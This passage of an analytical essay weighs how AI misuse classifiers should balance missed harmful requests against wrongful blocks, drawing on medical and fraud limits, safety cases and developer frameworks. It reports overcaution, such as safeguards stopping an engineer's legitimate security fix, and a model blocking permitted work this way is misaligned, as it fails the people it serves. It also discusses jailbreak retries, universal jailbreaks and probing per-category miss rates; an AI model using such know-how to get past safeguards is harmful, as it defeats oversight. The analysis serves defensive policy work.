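| Average score of harmful exchanges | False positives per day at 95% recall | Recall with the 0.05% cap | Recall under the 3% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 877,000 | 39% | 3% |
| 4 | 93,000 | 76% | 28% |
| 5 | 4,000 | 96% | 67% |

At an average of 5, the service could miss fewer than 5% of harmful exchanges and flag fewer than 0.05% of harmless ones, so it would no longer have to choose between the two limits.

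The highest thresholds are the least certain, because they depend on very few unusual harmless exchanges. If the harmless scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, false positives at the triage threshold would rise from 93,000 to about 250,000. At the 3% rule's threshold they would rise from 23 to about 670, nearly thirty times as many.

To confirm that the false positive rate was no higher than 23 in 10 million, the service would need to run about 1.3 million harmless test cases without a single flag.

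Real harmless traffic doesn't follow a single bell curve. Abbasi and colleagues found that one detector's precision was 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks, but changing only the mix of harmless sessions could move it from 3.9% to 11.7%. Suppose 1% of the invented service's harmless exchanges are legitimate security work and score 2 on average. At the threshold of 3.29, false positives would roughly triple, to about 15,000 a day. To get back under the 0.05% cap, the service would have to raise the threshold to 3.74, which would cut recall from 76% to 60%. Security professionals would still receive about four-fifths of the wrongful blocks.

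## The argument for borrowing, premise by premise

Depending on which field's limit it copied, the invented classifier flagged anything from no harmless exchanges a day to half a million. That makes copying look unwise, but one of the limits could still be right. The case for copying one has four premises:

1. Institutions weighed the two kinds of error carefully, so their limits express considered cost ratios.
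2. Good evidence supports those ratios.
3. The errors of AI safeguards are similar to the errors in those fields.
4. Developers can measure their own error rates.

If all four are true, the argument goes, a developer can adopt an established number, such as missing at most 5% of serious cases.

Even if the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the same error limit can imply different cost ratios. A 5% limit on misses implies a far higher ratio when one case in a million is serious than when one in eight is, so a developer who copies the 5% doesn't copy the judgement behind it. At most, the premises would justify borrowing a cost ratio and calculating a new threshold from it.

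### How well supported the ratios are

NICE's 3% threshold for cancer referrals fits the first premise best, because its committee weighed faster diagnosis against the burden of more tests, though without a formula or good economic studies. Neither the American surgeons nor the American radiologists said how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss.

The trauma limit has lasted for years, but that is weak evidence that it is sound. Hardly any trauma systems work within it, so its survival mostly shows that exceeding it has few consequences. The limit may still reflect what surgeons have seen happen to patients whose injuries a crew missed, even if nobody wrote down the reasons for it.

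The evidence is good on how much harm each error does, but poor on how to weigh one against the other. For cancer alone, the estimates and guidelines imply that a miss is as bad as anywhere from about 20 to 200 false positives. A developer could start from that range for a harm about as bad as a delayed cancer diagnosis, but would have to adjust it because a needless refusal is much milder than being told you may have cancer. If a refusal is a hundredth as bad, the range becomes 2,000 to 20,000 needless refusals per miss. The developer would also have to adjust for the harm a miss does, and the answer would then depend more on the adjustments than on the borrowed ratio.

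### Harms from trivial to catastrophic

A missed cancer harms one patient, but a harmful request that gets past an AI safeguard may hurt nobody or may contribute to a disaster. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for its most dangerous capabilities, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, sets a lower threshold that includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most misuse causes far less harm than either threshold.

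No single cost ratio could cover that range, but a developer could set a separate limit for each level of severity. The European fraud rules similarly set stricter rates for larger payments. Separate limits work well for harms that are common enough to count.

It works less well for catastrophes, where people disagree about the method itself. Some think a developer should treat a catastrophe as a very large harm and multiply it by its probability, as with any other harm. But that probability is a guess, and if the estimated chance that an answer leads to a catastrophe is ten times too low, the threshold will be about ten times too high. Others think developers should take precautions without waiting for good estimates. But a developer who follows only that rule has no reason to stop adding precautions, because blocking one more category of biology questions can nearly always remove a little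 more risk.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for makers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data are poor, and agree that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk. The chapter doesn't explain how to turn these two principles into a threshold.

For catastrophic misuse, it probably makes more sense to limit the number of catastrophes a model is expected to cause than the share of harmful requests missed. Missing half the requests from people who could never build a weapon may do no damage, while missing 1% of those from a competent group could be disastrous.

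### Attackers who try again

Unlike an injured patient assessed by an ambulance crew, an attacker can reword a request and try again as often as he likes. If a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, he has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 95% chance in 59.

Misses can also be correlated, so two classifiers with the same recall can leave very different levels of danger. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 20 questions and can ask each one once. If each question has an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, recall is 95% and practically nobody gets all 20 answers. If instead one attacker in 20 has a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on any question, and the classifier stops everyone else, recall is still 95% but 5% of attackers get all 20 answers.

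Banks and airports also face adaptive opponents, so they are a better model here than hospitals. But neither field relies on a published limit on the share of attacks it may miss. European payment firms have a limit on losses, which they breach if criminals find a new trick, and governments keep the detection rates for airport scanners secret. Failure also has worse consequences for the attacker at an airport, since anyone caught with a bomb goes to prison, while someone whose prompt fails can usually write another. Developers can narrow this gap by banning accounts and checking identities, but both also burden honest users.

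### Costs that users did not accept

A woman who attends breast screening risks both a false alarm and a missed cancer. When American women said they would accept 500 false positives for each life saved, that life could have been their own. With AI, honest users bear the false positives, while the misses harm victims who may never have used the model. Asking users how many refusals they would accept gives those victims no say, and asking the public may give too little weight to the few professionals who get blocked most often.

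A developer could reply that a blocked user can go elsewhere. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of doing that. The engineer asked Claude Code for easy ways to make a product more secure. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. To get an exemption from the safeguards, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any exemption from data retention. The engineer switched to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

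The engineer argued that strict safeguards make the world less safe because criminals switch to models without them. The cost rule partly supports this, since $M$ is only the harm that a block prevents. If 90% of blocked attackers get equally good help elsewhere, a block prevents a tenth of the harm it would if they had no alternative, and the best threshold is about ten times as high.

However, the other model may be less capable. If those 90% switch to a model that makes them half as likely to succeed, the block still prevents 55% of the harm. GLM 5.3 was good enough for a small repair, but that doesn't show it could help someone plan a major cyberattack or build a weapon. The argument about unguarded models is therefore strongest for routine security work, which is also where false positives are most common.

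Both companies allow for what other developers do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't commit it to meeting the industry-wide standard alone. The level of risk each company accepts therefore depends partly on its competitors, whereas a hospital has no similar reason to miss more injuries because another hospital does.

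### Whether developers can measure the rates

Doctors can usually find out whether a woman had cancer. But whether an AI request was harmful often depends on what the user meant to do, and a security tester and a criminal can send the same words.

When harm is rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can badly distort a classifier's measured recall. Suppose reviewers label a day's traffic at the invented service and wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful. The exchanges labelled harmful will then include about 10,000 harmless ones and only 10 harmful ones. If the classifier correctly leaves 90% of those harmless exchanges unflagged, its recall will appear to be about 10%, even though it catches 76% of the harmful ones.

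A developer can avoid this problem by testing on requests that experts have written to be harmful, which also removes the need to know the base rate. But the result depends on how closely the test resembles real attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, notes that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect attackers to have, so that the results err on the side of caution. Developers can measure false positives fairly well, but they can measure recall only against particular testers using particular methods. Recall measured this way is enough to compare two versions of a classifier, but not to show that either meets a 5% ceiling on misses in real use.

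### Borrowing the procedure without the number

A weaker argument survives these objections. Even if a developer can't use another field's number, it can copy how that field writes, checks and changes its limits. This argument holds even if the harms differ, as long as developers are tempted by the same mistakes, such as reducing one type of error while ignoring the other.

Limits on both misses and false alarms transfer best to AI safeguards, since a classifier could meet a limit on misses alone by flagging everyone, as a trauma system could. But it may be that no available classifier meets both limits, as happened in the invented service when attackers disguised their requests. A developer should therefore decide in advance which limit to relax, or whether to withdraw the feature until it has a better classifier.

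Hardly any of these institutions state a cost ratio. Doing so is still useful, because critics can dispute a stated ratio more easily than a threshold whose meaning depends on the base rate. The weights Google DeepMind published for its probe come close to a stated ratio. For catastrophic harm, a developer could give a range of ratios and show whether its threshold makes sense across the whole range.

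Developers could measure a safeguard's misses while it is in use by inserting test attacks, as airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images. But airport screeners scored better on those images than they did in covert tests. Developers should expect a similar gap if they keep reusing old attacks, and should add new ones regularly.

An independent audit is useful only if it covers the error rates. Under the European fraud rules, an auditor checks how a firm calculates its fraud rate. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but the review does not assess substantive outcomes, so a company could pass it with a badly chosen threshold. The European Commission's chapter is stronger because developers who sign it generally give outside evaluators free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Comparing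 that version with the fully safeguarded one would show how much the safeguards prevent.

Appeals help people whom a safeguard wrongly blocks, but they are a poor way to count false positives, as Michigan's fraud accusations showed, so a developer should also review a random sample of blocked requests. Explaining a block in detail during an appeal could help an attacker reword the request, a risk that appeals in medicine don't carry. A developer can reduce this risk by correcting the decision without revealing the score or rule that produced it.

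Scheduled revision also transfers, but AI developers need a faster schedule. OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year, and the European Commission's chapter calls for a review every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or a weakened safeguard casts doubt on the framework. A year is reasonable for reconsidering how much risk to accept, but a new jailbreak may spread in days. Frequent revision is also risky because a developer can loosen a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz made a related complaint about version 3.0 of the policy, writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on and that the new version's basic principle was flexibility. A developer could address this by publishing the reason for each change and its effect on both kinds of error.

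### Deriving a limit from risk

A developer can start with the harm it is willing to risk and work back to the safeguards it needs, instead of borrowing a limit from another field. The UK government's AI Security Institute asks in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* which measures of a safeguard to use and what threshold suits a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

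A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases for misuse and takes its definition of the term from a British defence standard. The main alternative to borrowing a number from another field is therefore to borrow a procedure, the safety case.

The example concerns an assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer first chooses a limit, $T$, on the harm the assistant may be expected to add each year. It then tests the safeguards as follows:

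1. Experts write a set of requests that a real attacker would need answered.
2. A red team, whose members the developer pays to break the safeguards, tries to get useful answers. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds that time whenever the first team would have been banned.

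The result measures how much longer the safeguards make an attack take, rather than the miss rate. It directly accounts for attackers who retry, since every failed attempt adds to the time.

Next, the developer converts the delay into risk. Let $a$ be the number of attempts a year, $D$ the average damage from a successful one, and $f(t)$ the distribution of the time $t$ that attackers are willing to spend. Let $p_{\text{none}}(t)$ be their chance of success without the assistant and $p_{\text{guarded}}(t)$ their chance with the assistant and its safeguards. The added risk is

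$$U = aD\int_0^\infty \left[p_{\text{guarded}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)\right] f(t)\,dt$$

To find $p_{\text{guarded}}$, the developer takes the chance of success with an unguarded assistant and shifts it by the delay. If a task takes time $w$ without safeguards and evading them takes an extra $E(w)$, then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\big(w + E(w)\big) = p_{\text{unguarded}}(w)$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 people a year attempt an attack, and evading the safeguards makes everything take them three times as long. In nine months, they therefore get only as far as they would in three months without the safeguards.

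| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |

Without the assistant, there would be 0.08 successful attacks a year. An unguarded assistant would raise this to 0.92, and a guarded one to 0.16. The safeguards cut the added risk from 0.84 attacks a year to 0.08. If the limit on added risk is 0.1 attacks a year, or one extra attack every ten years, the developer can release the assistant.

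The developer keeps testing after release, because someone may find a better jailbreak. Its red team can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as real attackers might. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed $T$, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed $T$, because attackers still needed time to carry out their plans. A month would be far too long to respond to an attack that takes only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

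The results also depend on the red team's motives. A tester who owns shares in the developer might not try hard to find flaws that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend testers who have no such stake and who earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards.

This method has a clear advantage over a borrowed ceiling on misses because $T$ limits the harm itself. But it still requires the number of attackers, which nobody knows. With 150 attackers instead of 100, the added risk in the example would be 0.12 and the assistant would fail. Experts also have to estimate how long attackers would persist and how likely they are to succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the same point about risk limits in general, which measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably.

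The example covers only novices and treats each attempt as independent. A well-funded team could share one jailbreak among many people and might not care about a delay of a few months. The simulation also leaves out new attackers who could be attracted by news of a universal jailbreak.

A larger gap is that the model has no term for false positives, so a developer could meet any limit by blocking everything. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations could amount to "crying wolf", but the burden they mention falls on AI companies rather than on users. To close this gap, the developer could run the tests at several classifier thresholds and choose the one with the fewest false positives among those that keep the added risk below $T$. If even that threshold blocked too much honest work, the developer would need a better classifier or a more limited release.

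### What frameworks and rules now require

Neither company's framework sets a numerical limit on misses or false positives. For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of its effectiveness and a level it must reach. Its suggested tests for monitors include precision and recall, which cover both errors. An internal advisory group tries to recommend safeguards that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

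Anthropic sets its standard by comparison instead of by a rate. For known chemical and biological weapons, it promises classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with exemptions for trusted users. This standard prevents a decline from a known starting point, but it doesn't show that the starting point was good enough or limit how many honest requests the classifiers may block.

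The EU rules are similar. The think tank CSET calls the European Commission's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models. Under the chapter, each developer defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, justifies them and adds a safety margin. This margin allows for mistakes in the risk assessment and for safeguards that fail, so it differs from the band of harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", but the chapter sets no miss rate to define "sufficiently". It also encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but gives no number for false positives.

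OpenAI also wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework describes how the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it sets no error rate that a monitor must meet. A developer could follow all of these documents and still choose almost any operating point, as long as it could defend the remaining risk.

### Who should set the limit

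At present, AI developers decide whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky.

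Developers know their models and traffic best, and can act within hours. But they earn money from releasing models and bear only a small part of any damage the models cause. Their judgements are also hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many companies promise to act when a model gives attackers "significant" help, and that each has to decide for itself what "significant" means.

A regulator has a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but may lack the staff to do it well. When the EU chapter came out in 2025, the experts who led its drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to follow developments in the most advanced AI. Governments can also decide abruptly, as the June suspension of Fable 5 showed.

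Expert panels set most of the medical limits. Experts are well suited to estimating how likely an attack is to succeed, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how many vaccine researchers it is worth blocking for a small reduction in risk. NICE's committee gave most weight to patients' views on that kind of question. The European Commission's chapter lists public surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information, but developers don't have to use them.

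It would make sense to divide the decision. A public body could set the acceptable level of added risk and the acceptable burden on honest users, after hearing from users and the wider public. Experts could estimate the risks, developers could choose thresholds that meet both limits, and independent auditors could check the results. Anthropic itself argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until such a public body exists, developers could at least publish their limits and say who helped choose them.

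### Whether to publish thresholds

Publishing the limits would let outsiders check whether a developer keeps to them and help honest users choose a model that suits their work. Developers would also find it harder to loosen a safeguard quietly and describe the change as better accuracy.

The main objection is that attackers would read the figures too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says it left out proprietary details and information that could help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to share enough to help defenders but not enough to guide attackers.

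How serious this objection is depends on what the developer publishes. An attacker who knows that a classifier misses 5% of harmful requests still doesn't know which 5%. He could use a separate miss rate for each kind of weapon to find the weakest defence, and the test prompts or exact scoring rules could help him get past it. A developer could therefore publish its overall error rates, its limit on added risk and its cost ratio, and show the rest only to auditors. It should also give its red team everything it plans to publish, because a test by people who know less than the attackers will make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

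Some withheld information will protect the company more than the public. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports and to try to explain it briefly. It also plans to have outside reviewers read nearly complete versions and judge whether the redactions are reasonable. But it requires this only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that can largely automate AI research, or when its trust asks for a review. In the EU, developers who sign the chapter give regulators their safety reports without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Regulators can then check thresholds that the public can't see, as governments do with airport scanners.
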